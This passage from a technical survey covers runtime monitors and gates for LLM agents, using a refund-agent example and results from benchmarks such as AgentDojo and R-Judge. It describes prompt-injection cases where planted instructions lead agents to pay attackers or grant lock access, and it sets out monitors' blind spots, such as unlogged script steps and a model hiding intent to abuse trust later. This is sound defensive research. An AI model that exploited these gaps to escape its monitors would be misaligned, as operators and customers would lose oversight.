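TRAC's method for counting repeated violations can report a permitted action as a violation, because the software resets a rule to its original form after every final verdict, including "satisfied". Suppose the shop writes R1 as "no refund until an approval". An approval satisfies the rule and triggers a reset, so the monitor then reports the approved refund as a violation. The shop can avoid this by having the labeller supply the predicate "someone has already approved this order" and requiring it to be true at every refund. This version never receives a final "satisfied" verdict, so an approval doesn't trigger a reset.

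### Predicting a violation

An extension of TRAC tries to act before the agent breaks a rule. At each step, the agent's model writes several possible three-step continuations, and the software counts how many would break a rule. If 2 of 10 continuations break R1, the estimated risk is 20%. The model writes these steps without new tool results, so it has to predict whether the supervisor will approve a refund.

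Alamdari and colleagues tried three ways for the software to intervene when the risk passes a threshold. The first generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. The second uses the prompt to remind the model what the rule still requires. The third takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules. In every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations, and task scores stayed roughly the same.

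The researchers chose models that were capable enough for the tasks but still broke rules fairly often. A stronger model might have less room to improve. The benefit varied with the model and the environment, so an operator would need to compare the methods again after an upgrade.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts violations from records of past runs. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each moment to a state, which is a combination of a few predicates such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves, or about 17%, from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen.

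These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The safety rule is written in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL that can describe all possible futures from a given state. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

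Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded 30 runs per household task with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, and then measured how different settings affected its behaviour:

| Response | Intervenes if predicted safety is below | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
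| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting is very safe mainly because the agent hardly finishes anything. A warning lets the agent finish far more, but its effect depends on how the model responds.

The best threshold also differs between systems. In tests on Apollo, self-driving software that doesn't use a language model, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but its warnings came anywhere from 15.84 to 0.01 seconds before a violation. At 50%, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe cases. In the household tests, stopping at 30% still left 29.2% of outcomes unsafe.

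A model upgrade makes ProbGuard's chain out of date. Suppose the shop's old model obtained approval first in 98 of 100 recorded refund sessions. Ignoring a small correction for rare moves, ProbGuard would predict a 98% chance of staying safe at the start of a session. If a new model skips approval in 20 of 100 sessions, the true chance is 80%, which should trigger a warning if the threshold is 90%. But ProbGuard does not update the chain during use, so it still predicts 98% and gives no warning. TRAC's estimates adjust automatically because they come from whichever model is running, though its threshold may still need retuning.

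Relearning the chain could take many runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs to be 95% confident that a household prediction is within 10 percentage points of the truth. They used 30 runs, so that guarantee doesn't cover their results. The calculation also assumes that the chosen predicates capture everything relevant about the agent's history.

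### What each tool needs from the model

None of the six tools needs the model's weights to detect a violation, and only one version of Agent-C needs token probabilities. The tools differ more in how much of each is fitted to a particular model.

| Tool | Specification language | Point of intervention | Model access needed | Parts learned or tuned on one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | Triggers, Python checks and responses | Before an action, after its result or at the end of the task | Proposed actions; prompting for self-examination | None in general rules; rules written from examples may fit only the behaviour in them |
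| AgenticRV | That of whichever monitors the operator attaches | Before calls that the developer has wrapped | Events from the agent's software | None in the event layer; limits counted in steps may fit one model's habits |
| Agent-C | "Before", "After" and similar terms, translated into first-order logic | Before each tool call | Proposed calls and re-prompting; token probabilities for the cheaper version | None in the check; the number of retries needed varies by model |
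| Soteria | First-order rules and tool contracts | Before the task, before each call and after each result | Proposed calls; prompting for a plan | None in the gate; success depends on how well the model writes and follows plans |
| TRAC | LTL | After each output; before the next one when predicting | Inputs and outputs; extra samples for prediction | The labeller's measured accuracy, the risk threshold and the choice of intervention |
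| ProbGuard | CTL | When predicted safety falls below a threshold | The agent's observed states; prompting for warnings | The whole Markov chain and the threshold |

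## Which properties can a monitor check, and which can it enforce?

A gate can stop an unapproved refund, but it can't make an agent confirm a refund that has already gone out. This limit follows from the form of the two rules, so better engineering wouldn't remove it. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory for ordinary programs between the 1980s and the early 2000s. It carries over to agents, with the important difference that many of an agent's tool calls are irreversible.

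### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite traces. A finite run counts as repeating its final state forever. A prefix is any finite beginning of a trace.

- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P has a prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite trace has some continuation that puts it in P.

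R1 is a safety property because nothing that happens after an unapproved refund can repair the violation. The same is true of R2, which the agent violates as soon as a refund takes a customer's total above $200. R4 is also a safety property if the labeller recognises misstatements correctly. R3 is a liveness property because, however many refunds the agent has left unconfirmed, it could still confirm them all.

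Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the version of R1 that uses the ordinary "until" has a safety part that forbids a refund before an approval and a liveness part that requires an approval to eventually occur. In general, the safety part contains every trace whose prefixes can all be extended to traces in P. For R3, every possible trace meets this condition, so the safety part forbids nothing.

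### Rules that never produce a verdict

Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a final verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". The formula GF p, which means that p happens infinitely often, is not monitorable. Suppose p means that the agent checks the fraud list. Whether the agent has made a million checks or none, it could still keep checking forever or stop for good. No finite trace can show whether the rule is satisfied or violated, so the monitor has a single state and always reports "undecided".

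R3 fails in the same way, since it stays undecided as long as the trace continues. Such rules are common. 44 of the 97 formulas were not monitorable in the collection of practical specifications that Bauer and colleagues used to measure their monitors' size.

For a shop this is less serious than it sounds, because real sessions end and R3 then gets a final verdict, though too late for a gate to use. Xiao and colleagues prove that if a contract's assumption held and its guarantee is a safety property, a live check and a later replay always agree about the guarantee. R3 is not a safety property, so the live check can find no failure during a whole session and the replay can still report one.

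Some monitorable rules are not safety properties. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, p or q must hold at every step until r happens, or else p must hold forever. The rule is satisfied once r happens and violated if none of the three holds at an earlier step. An endless run in which only q holds also violates the rule, but the monitor never raises an alarm because r could still happen. An endless run without an alarm therefore proves compliance with a safety property, but not with every monitorable rule.

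### Why a monitor that only halts a program enforces only safety

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor follows a single run, so the rule has to judge each run on its own.
- The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might stop at any moment. If a prefix is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to reject it, even if later steps would have put things right.
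- The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it never stops anything.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. R3 fails the second condition because a session that has just issued a refund is unacceptable as it stands, so the monitor would have to forbid refunds altogether. Schneider adds that letting the program try a different step after the monitor blocks one, as most agent gates do, doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

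A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. If the shop requires a confirmation within an hour, R3 becomes a safety property, because nothing later in the trace can fix the violation once an hour has passed without a confirmation. Stopping the agent doesn't prevent this violation, since the hour still passes. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

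A gate can, however, enforce a deadline counted in steps. If the shop allows at most three other actions between a refund and its confirmation, the gate blocks the fourth. The agent then can't do other work until it confirms the refund, but it can still do nothing. Schneider makes the same point about a seller whose only permitted action after being paid is to deliver the service. The rule blocks the seller's other actions but doesn't guarantee delivery.

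### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) considers a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions of its own.

Monitors are judged by two standards, soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if the actions it lets through always obey the rule, and transparent if it leaves a run unchanged whenever that run already obeys the rule. Transparency matters because a gate that blocked every action would be sound for R1, R2 and R4.

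Suppose for simplicity that one confirmation covers all earlier refunds. An edit automaton can then enforce R3. When the program attempts a refund, the monitor holds it back and returns a success result to the program. If the program next looks up an order, the monitor holds that back too, to preserve the order of events. When the program sends the confirmation, the monitor releases all three actions in sequence. If the program never sends the confirmation, the monitor does not release the refund. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

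This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite trace obeys such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so the monitor has infinitely many chances to release what it holds. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

But R3 isn't one if each refund needs its own confirmation. A program could refund order 1, refund order 2, confirm 1, refund 3, confirm 2, and continue like this forever. It confirms every refund, but from the first refund onwards at least one is always unconfirmed, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release everything. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with a program that opens and closes resources. The monitor could enforce R3 if the shop let it reorder events and release each refund together with its confirmation.

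### Why no gate enforces R3

An edit automaton has to report success for an action that hasn't happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes impossible. A monitor can't just report that an e-mail was sent if the program needs the reply. Agents have this problem constantly, because they choose each step using the results of earlier tool calls. Suppose the shop's confirmation has to include a receipt number from the payment system. The monitor would hold the refund until the agent sent the confirmation, but the agent couldn't send it without the receipt number, which the payment system issues only after paying the refund.

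In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that must answer each proposed action at once. The gate can allow the action, block it or replace it with another, but it can't undo an action it has allowed. Ray shows that no such gate can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed".

Suppose that some gate did this soundly and transparently. The agent proposes its first refund, and the session could continue in either of two ways:

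- **Session A:** the agent confirms the refund and then looks up orders forever.
- **Session B:** the agent looks up orders forever and never confirms.

Sessions A and B have the same history when the agent proposes the refund, so the gate must either block it in both or allow it in both. If the gate blocks the refund, it changes session A, which obeyed the rule, so the gate isn't transparent. If it allows the refund, the money has been paid out in session B, and blocking the lookups won't produce a confirmation.

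A transparent gate cannot replace any lookup in session B with a confirmation, because an agent that was going to confirm after that lookup would have obeyed the rule, and the gate would have changed its run. R3 has no deadline, so this is true after any number of lookups. The gate therefore has to let them all through, and session B breaks the rule.

Replacing the refund doesn't solve the problem either. A different action changes session A, and an equivalent payment leaves the gate with the same problem. Ray also shows that making random choices doesn't solve it.

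This proof needs a small change to Ray's formal definitions. They count a run as unsafe only if it has a prefix that cannot be extended to a run that obeys the rule, and under R3 every prefix can be extended this way. The proof works if an infinite run counts as safe only when it obeys the rule.

The result applies only to gates that do nothing except answer proposals. Software that receives a signal when the session ends could send any missing confirmations itself. AgentSpec would allow this, since it can carry out a fixed action at the end of a task. The shop could also build the refund tool so that every payment automatically queues a confirmation e-mail. In both designs, ordinary code sends the confirmation that R3 requires, so compliance no longer depends on whether a new model sends it.

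### Exactly which rules a gate can enforce

Ray's main theorem extends this argument to every rule that at least one trace can obey. Assuming the predicates are correct, a gate can enforce such a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognise the rule's good prefixes. A good prefix is a finite trace that can still be extended to obey the rule.

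A gate that can recognise good prefixes can enforce the rule. It adds each proposed action to the trace so far and blocks the action if the result is no longer a good prefix, so it never blocks an action in a run that obeys the rule.

The other direction generalises the proof about R3. If a rule isn't a safety property, some trace breaks it even though every prefix of that trace could still be completed legally. A transparent gate must allow each step, because that step could belong to a legal run, so it allows the whole violating trace.

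The condition about memory depends on how the gate is built. Ray's model has a fixed set of states, a fixed number of stored values and separate counters for each key, such as each customer. R1 needs a record of which orders have an approval, and R2 needs a total for each customer and day. If the gate can run any program, the condition is that some program can decide whether a given prefix is good.

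The theorem covers every possible sequence of proposals, whichever model produces them, including those of an agent that adapts to the gate's answers.

Ferrando proves a similar result and lists the conditions that the software around the gate has to meet. One that is easy to overlook is that the gate has to check and release actions one at a time. Suppose the agent proposes two $120 refunds to the same customer in parallel. If the gate checks both before counting either, each looks acceptable under R2 and the customer receives $240. A shop whose old model made one call at a time might not discover this fault until it switched to a model that makes several at once.

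For rules such as R4, whose predicates come from a fallible labelling model, Ray offers a statistical limit on risk instead of a guarantee.

### Can software check the rules themselves?

Before deploying a rule, a shop might want to know whether the rule can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray shows that a program that can always answer this question exists for only some kinds of rules.

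Rules like R2 are on the safe side of the boundary for two reasons. First, if amounts are in whole dollars, the program only has to distinguish 202 values of a customer's daily total, one for each amount from $0 to $200 and one for anything higher. The exact figure above the cap doesn't matter because the total can't come down again. Second, the program can examine a single imaginary customer, because one customer's total never affects another's. If any sequence of events could take a customer over the cap, the events about that customer alone would do it.

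The gate starts a new counter for each customer each day, so the total doesn't have to fall when a new day begins, but the gate needs a trustworthy clock to label the days. The same method covers a rule that the agent must send nothing after a customer revokes access, since that takes only a yes-or-no flag. For all rules of this kind, the analysis needs memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although it can take a long time.

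The analysis becomes impossible in general if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up and can test whether each is zero. Two such counters and a short list of instructions can simulate any computer program, so for any program, someone can write a rule that the agent breaks exactly when that program finishes. A tool that could always determine whether such a rule can block anything could also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

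A shop can approach this boundary without noticing. A refund total that falls when a customer returns the money is a counter that goes down. Comparing two totals that only grow, such as a customer's refunds and purchases, can have the same effect. A gate can still enforce such rules, but the shop can no longer be sure that an automatic checker will always be able to analyse them.

The needed properties of a particular set of rules may still be provable. *Tether* (2026) describes an agent policy with 24 rules and many exceptions, and proves that no finite sequence of allowed actions, from any starting state, violates any of seven safety requirements. A language model searched for either a proof or a counterexample, with the proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

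### The four rules classified

| Rule | Can a monitor check it? | Can a gate enforce it? | Formalism needed | Nearest enforceable substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1: no refund before an approval | Yes, at the moment of the refund | Yes | Temporal logic with order numbers, such as MFOTL | None needed |
| R2: at most $200 per customer per day | Yes, at the moment of the refund | Yes, if it handles refunds one at a time and has a reliable clock | A counter for each customer and day | None needed |
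| R3: every refund eventually confirmed | Only when the session ends | No | Temporal logic with "eventually" | Block other actions until the agent sends the confirmation, or have ordinary code send it |
| R4: no misstatement of the policy | Only as well as the labeller can | Only as well as the labeller can, and only if it holds each message before sending | "Always" and "not", plus a predicate about meaning | Allow only messages built from approved text |

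The substitutes for R3 and R4 have drawbacks. If the e-mail service fails, an agent that must confirm a refund before doing anything else can't help the customer further. Approved text lets ordinary code enforce a stricter version of R4, but it removes much of the flexibility the shop wanted from a language model.

### Rates and averages

Some requirements concern many sessions together. Suppose the shop wants its agent to pay at least 95% of valid claims in the long run. No finite record can show whether the agent meets this requirement, because enough later claims could still move the rate above or below 95%.

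A monitor can check the requirement if it covers a fixed window. If the agent has to pay at least 95 of the next 100 valid claims, it breaks the rule when it turns down a sixth valid claim. A gate still can't enforce this rule, since it can't make the agent pay, but it can enforce upper limits on the agent's own actions. If at most 5 of the next 100 refunds may go out without a photograph of the damage, the gate blocks the sixth refund that lacks one.

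Without a window, a monitor can estimate the rate instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues built monitors that do this for fairness measures, such as whether two groups receive favourable decisions equally often (*Monitoring of Static Fairness*, 2025). After each event, the monitor reports how biased the system has been so far, with a margin of error.

Suppose the agent has paid 620 of 1,000 claims from one region and 550 of 1,000 from another, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the claims are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap might still arise because the regions differ in how many of their claims are valid.

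Henzinger and colleagues offer two kinds of error bound. A pointwise bound is reliable at any one moment, but a shop that checks the estimate after every session has many chances of a false alarm. A uniform bound holds at all moments together, which makes it safer for continuous monitoring. The method assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain. If the shop upgrades the model during monitoring, the estimate mixes the behaviour of two models, so it would be better to start a new estimate after the upgrade.

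### Comparisons between runs

Equal treatment of individuals is harder to express. Suppose two customers submit claims that are identical except for the customer's name, and the agent pays one and refuses the other. Each session satisfies R1 to R4, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two sessions.

Requirements of this kind are called hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, while a hyperproperty, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) defines it, is a set of acceptable sets of traces. LTL can't express hyperproperties, so researchers use an extension, HyperLTL, in which a formula can refer to several traces by name. Equal treatment becomes:

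∀π ∀π′ (same_claim(π, π′) → (F refund(π) ↔ F refund(π′)))

This property requires that, for any two sessions π and π′ with the same claim, the agent eventually issues a refund in both or in neither. One such pair proves a violation if both sessions have ended and only one included a refund.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) develops monitors for traces that arrive in parallel or one after another. In the parallel case, the shop could run the agent twice on each claim, changing only the name and simulating the payments, and release a refund only if the two decisions match. In the sequential case, the monitor stores finished sessions and compares each new one with them. If the agent refused the customer in the earlier session, a gate could block the refund in the later one. That would treat both customers equally, but it isn't what the shop wants. If the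 agent paid the earlier customer, the gate can't make it pay the later one.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on some hyperproperties. Suppose every session in which the agent refuses a claim requires another in which a supervisor reviews the refusal. If sessions keep arriving, the monitor can't report a violation, because the review might still come, and it can't report that the property holds, because the agent might refuse another claim. If the number of sessions is fixed in advance, the monitor can decide at the end. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) discusses how monitoring depends on the way traces arrive.

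The logic ignores randomness, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that the name made the difference. The shop would need many pairs, plus a baseline from identical claims under identical names. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) takes a similar statistical approach to comparing two runs. It also describes work by Stein and colleagues, who pooled evidence from 10 to 600 traces to find abuse spread over many sessions, which a judge that reads one trace at a time can't detect.

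Secrecy is another hyperproperty. Suppose nothing in one customer's file may influence what the agent tells another customer. As Schneider explains, whether information has leaked in one run depends on what the program would have produced in other runs. A gate can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to message one customer after reading another's file in the same session. This prevents that kind of leak but also blocks messages that would reveal nothing.

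### What the agent would have done, and why

A shop may also want to forbid refunds that the agent issues because of instructions hidden in an attachment. This rule is counterfactual because it depends on whether the agent would have issued the refund without those instructions. The trace can't show this, since it records only what the agent did when the instructions were present.

A monitor can partly check whether the user's request caused an action by running the agent again. Xiao and colleagues mention MELON, a tool that repeats a run with the request masked. If the agent proposes the same refund in both runs, something other than the request probably prompted it. This check takes additional model calls, and its result depends on the model that is running.

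In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) formally link counterfactuals to comparisons of runs by translating a logic for counterfactual explanations into a logic for hyperproperties. They conclude that a program can decide whether a given system meets such a requirement. The program needs a formal description of everything the system might do, which nobody has for a language model, so a monitor can only sample a few alternatives.

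Rules about intent are even harder to check. Two models might issue the same approved refunds in every situation, one to help customers and the other to build trust that it plans to abuse later. Until their behaviour differs, no monitor that reads only traces can tell them apart, however many sessions it compares. The shop can require the agent to name the customer request behind each refund, and code can check that the request exists and asks for that amount, but not that it was the agent's reason for paying.

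## What can a monitor not see?

No gate can enforce R3, the rule about confirmations, even with a perfect record of the session. This is a limit of logic, and the shop can get around it only by changing the rule. With a limit of observation, the rule may be easy to enforce in principle, but the events that reach the monitor leave out the fact that decides the case. The shop can often fix this by recording more.

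### When two histories look the same

A monitor rarely receives everything that happened. The software in front of it drops some events and some details of others, and the labeller reduces the rest to predicates. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when this loses nothing important. Let H be the set of histories that can occur where the agent is used. For each history *h*, let obs(*h*) be what the monitor receives and b(*h*) the correct answer, such as "this refund is allowed". A monitor can always answer correctly if and only if, for any two histories *h* and *h*′ in H:

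obs(*h*) = obs(*h*′) implies b(*h*) = b(*h*′)

A monitor can always be correct only if any two histories that look alike to it call for the same answer. If two such histories need different answers, the monitor will give both the same answer and be wrong about one. If there is no such pair, a table with the correct answer for each possible view would be a correct monitor, although nobody may know how to compute it.

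R1 fails this condition if the labeller drops the order number:

| What happened | What the monitor receives | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval for order 1182, then a refund on 1182 | approve, refund | Allow |
| Approval for order 1182, then a refund on 1183 | approve, refund | Block |

Rewriting R1 in a richer logic such as MFOTL wouldn't help, because the events no longer contain the number. The gate can either allow the refund in both sessions or block it in both, which is safe but stops a legitimate payment.

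The condition also depends on which histories can occur. If every session concerns a single order, dropping the number causes no mistakes. But sessions may be limited to one order only because of how the old model worked. If a new model handles two orders in one session, it adds histories like the second row to H, and the unchanged monitor starts making mistakes.

Filtering can also change what a rule about time means. Under Ferrando's six-step limit on the age of an approval, each completed tool call counts as two steps. If an agent obtains an approval, looks up three orders and then proposes a refund, the lookups take six steps, so the refund comes seven steps after the approval and the gate blocks it. If someone filters out lookups to save computing time, the refund comes one step after the approval and the gate allows it. The formula and the agent's behaviour are the same in both cases,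 so anyone who changes the filter has to check the condition again.

### Inferring a hidden event

A monitor can sometimes infer an event it cannot see. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, applies the usual three verdicts to hidden events. The monitor reports that a rule holds or fails only if that verdict is correct for every possible run that matches its observations, and otherwise stays undecided. In one of Bollig's examples, an error is invisible but a visible signal always follows two steps later, so the monitor can infer the error. In another, a run with an error looks the same as a run without one, so the monitor can never tell whether an error occurred. In a third, the signal always comes eventually, but with no limit on the delay.

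If an employee pays a refund by hand through the payment company's website, the trace contains no refund call. The shop can still find the refund by comparing the trace with the payment company's nightly statement, provided the statement lists every payment. The statement arrives after the refund has been paid, so this check can support a report but not a gate.

Bollig's method requires a description of every run the system could produce, and nobody has one for a language model. After a model upgrade, inferences based on how the payment company works should still hold, but those based on the agent's habits may not.

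Sometimes nothing that reaches the monitor reveals the problem. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents' add-on skills, gives an example in which the steps that mattered took place inside a script and left no trace. A monitor can also receive a wrong call and fail to detect the mistake. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers altered 374 tool calls so that they were wrong but still had a valid format. Their monitor raised an alarm in 3.2% of these runs and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the change. If the shop's agent confuses order 1182 with order 1128 and uses the wrong number for both the approval and the refund, it still complies with R1. Only the customer's message shows that it chose the wrong order.

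### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded runs against five approval rules. Each rule covers one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending information out, or operating or reconfiguring a device.

The rules flagged 71.8% of the attack chains in STAC, but STAC contains only attacks, so it can't show how often the rules would flag harmless work. The AgentDojo benchmark includes runs both with and without attacks. Its agents handle banking, travel bookings, office work and Slack messages, and in the attack runs the data they read contains instructions planted by an attacker. The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 runs without any attack (29.3%, 95% interval 22% to 38%).

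Attacks are much rarer in real use than in a benchmark. If 1 run in 100 contained a successful attack, then at these rates only about 1 in 42 flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the rules to select runs for human review, not to block actions.

The flags tended to come early enough for a gate to act on them. A rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%.

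### Why the rules flagged so much ordinary work

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules in effect flag every risky action. A list of keywords would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where the agent's normal job is to make payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

Without timestamps, Kekatos and colleagues also had to write their own logs to show that the monitor could check rules about expiring approvals.

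In AgentDojo, the user sends one message describing the task and the agent then works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve its actions. In STAC, the user can reply, and 39 of the 483 chains contain words granting permission. Those words come before the harmful step in only three chains.

They compared this with 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, where the agent needs the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. Customers sent about seven messages per conversation, and in 52.5% of the recordings they gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. So the lack of approvals comes from the way researchers build attack benchmarks, and approvals may be common in agents' ordinary work. But the τ-bench recordings have no labelled attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the rules would catch when approvals are present.

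None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so a labeller has to recognise when customers give permission in ordinary words. A shop whose supervisors approve refunds through a tool avoids that problem.

Even a labeller written in ordinary code can mislabel a trace. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names, including "ack" for "acknowledge". But "slack" also contains "ack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. Fixing this raised the detection rate in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

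### Checking where a payee came from

Some recordings do contain history that a temporal rule can use. Take two banking runs in which the agent reads its inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, the account number appears only in the text of an e-mail. Nothing in the payment call itself separates the two, but this rule does:

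G ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p))

It requires the payee of every transfer to have appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues tested it on banking, and a similar rule for e-mail recipients on office work:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any payment without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
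| Any information sent out without an approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| E-mail to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking comparison used only 25 harmless runs, so the drop from 44% to 24% means that five runs were no longer flagged. Across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, 75 were no longer flagged, a drop of about 11 percentage points. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. The rule still flags every payment to a new payee, including legitimate ones.

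Outsiders can write into the history that a monitor relies on, but in the cases Kekatos and colleagues tested, the check worked again when the monitor relied only on values from lookups the agent had issued.

### Twelve fields for every event

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event to make rules about history testable. The third column shows how they apply to the refund agent.

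| Fields | What they would record | Use in the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `timestamp` | When the event happened | Letting approvals expire |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Who did what, and with which tool | Recognising a refund |
| `object`, `recipient` | What the action affected, and who received something | Matching a refund to its order and customer |
| `approval_id` | Which approval covers the action | Stopping one approval from paying for two refunds |
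| `session_id` | Which session the event belongs to | Keeping one conversation's events apart from another's |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where a value came from, and whether to trust it | Checking the account that receives the money |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The situation before and after the action | Checking that a refund changed the order as expected |

The benchmarks record the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient. They lack timestamps, approval IDs, session IDs, trust information and the state before and after each action. Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording all this would take little extra work, because the software that runs the agent already has this information when it makes the call.

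The list has no field for an amount, which R2 needs, so the shop would have to add one. An `approval_id` field stays empty if nobody gets the chance to approve anything.

### Rules about meaning

Suppose the agent tells a customer that the shop never refunds sale items, although the shop's policy allows such refunds. This violates R4 but involves no tool call. The agent's tool calls are the same as in a session where it explains the policy correctly, so by Ferrando's condition, no monitor that receives only tool calls can check R4.

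Even if the monitor also receives the messages, R4 still depends on a labeller that can make mistakes. Ray's example, a rule against sending personal information, depends on one too.

Some false statements are easier to catch. If the agent reports a refund that it never issued, a labeller only has to recognise the claim, and code can then check the trace for the refund.

To find out how many rules code can enforce, Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, went through the written rules for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. All but five of these needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The rules that code probably couldn't enforce mostly concerned:

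- **Style**, such as a medical assistant staying neutral.
- **Invented information**. One benchmark forbids the agent to provide anything that didn't come from the user or the tools. R4 is a rule of this type.
- **The order of a conversation**, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. Temporal logic handles the order easily, but someone has to recognise each question in free text.
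- **Common sense**, such as deciding whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

The 74% is probably too high for agents in general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% stated no rules and another 24% stated only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". The 74% therefore applies to rules that someone had already made fairly precise. For the medical assistant, whose rules a language model wrote, the share was 60%.

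A team can sometimes replace a vague rule with one that code can check. For example, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This makes the rule enforceable, but it also blocks the tools for a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" until they reply with that exact word. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from offering compensation in a message.

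### Two very different results on R-Judge

Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, collected short records of agents at work, a little over half of them unsafe, to test whether language models can recognise dangerous behaviour. Kekatos and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both replayed monitors over a version with 301 unsafe and 270 safe records, with very different results:

| | Unsafe records flagged | Flagged records that were unsafe | F1 score |
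| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five general rules | 23.6% | 62% | 34% |
| ContrAgent's contracts | 87.0% | 97.0% | 91.8% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only if both are high. The five rules' score comes from the 71 unsafe and 44 safe records they flagged. A program that flagged every record would score 69%. GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, scored 74%.

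Kekatos and colleagues' explanation for their low result is at most partial. They say that most of the unsafe records are harmful only because of what a text means, as with bad advice or misinformation. But Yuan and colleagues took 414 of their original 569 records from a benchmark of planted instructions, and their detailed scores imply that about 200 of the 300 unsafe records came from it. In these cases, the agent typically does something an attacker wanted. In one example, the planted instruction is to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock, an action that should appear in the tool calls.

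The five rules can miss such an action because the labeller's list of approval words includes "grant". It would label a tool that grants a guest access to a lock as an approval instead of a risky action.

Xiao and colleagues attribute their result mainly to one contract, which requires an agent that has read untrusted content to get a new confirmation before it sends anything out. Their formula has the same form as R1, forbidding such a call until a confirmation occurs. Since the five general rules also require permission before risky actions, most of the gap probably comes from how each team defined its predicates rather than from the logic.

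The contracts also had an advantage because they were written for the test. Xiao and colleagues drew them from R-Judge's own list of ten risk types, which includes privacy leaks, financial loss and data loss. Writing rules from a list of known dangers is sensible, and a shop should do the same with its own policy. But the 91.8% measures how well the contracts find dangers that the researchers knew were in the test, so it is weak evidence about dangers missing from the list.

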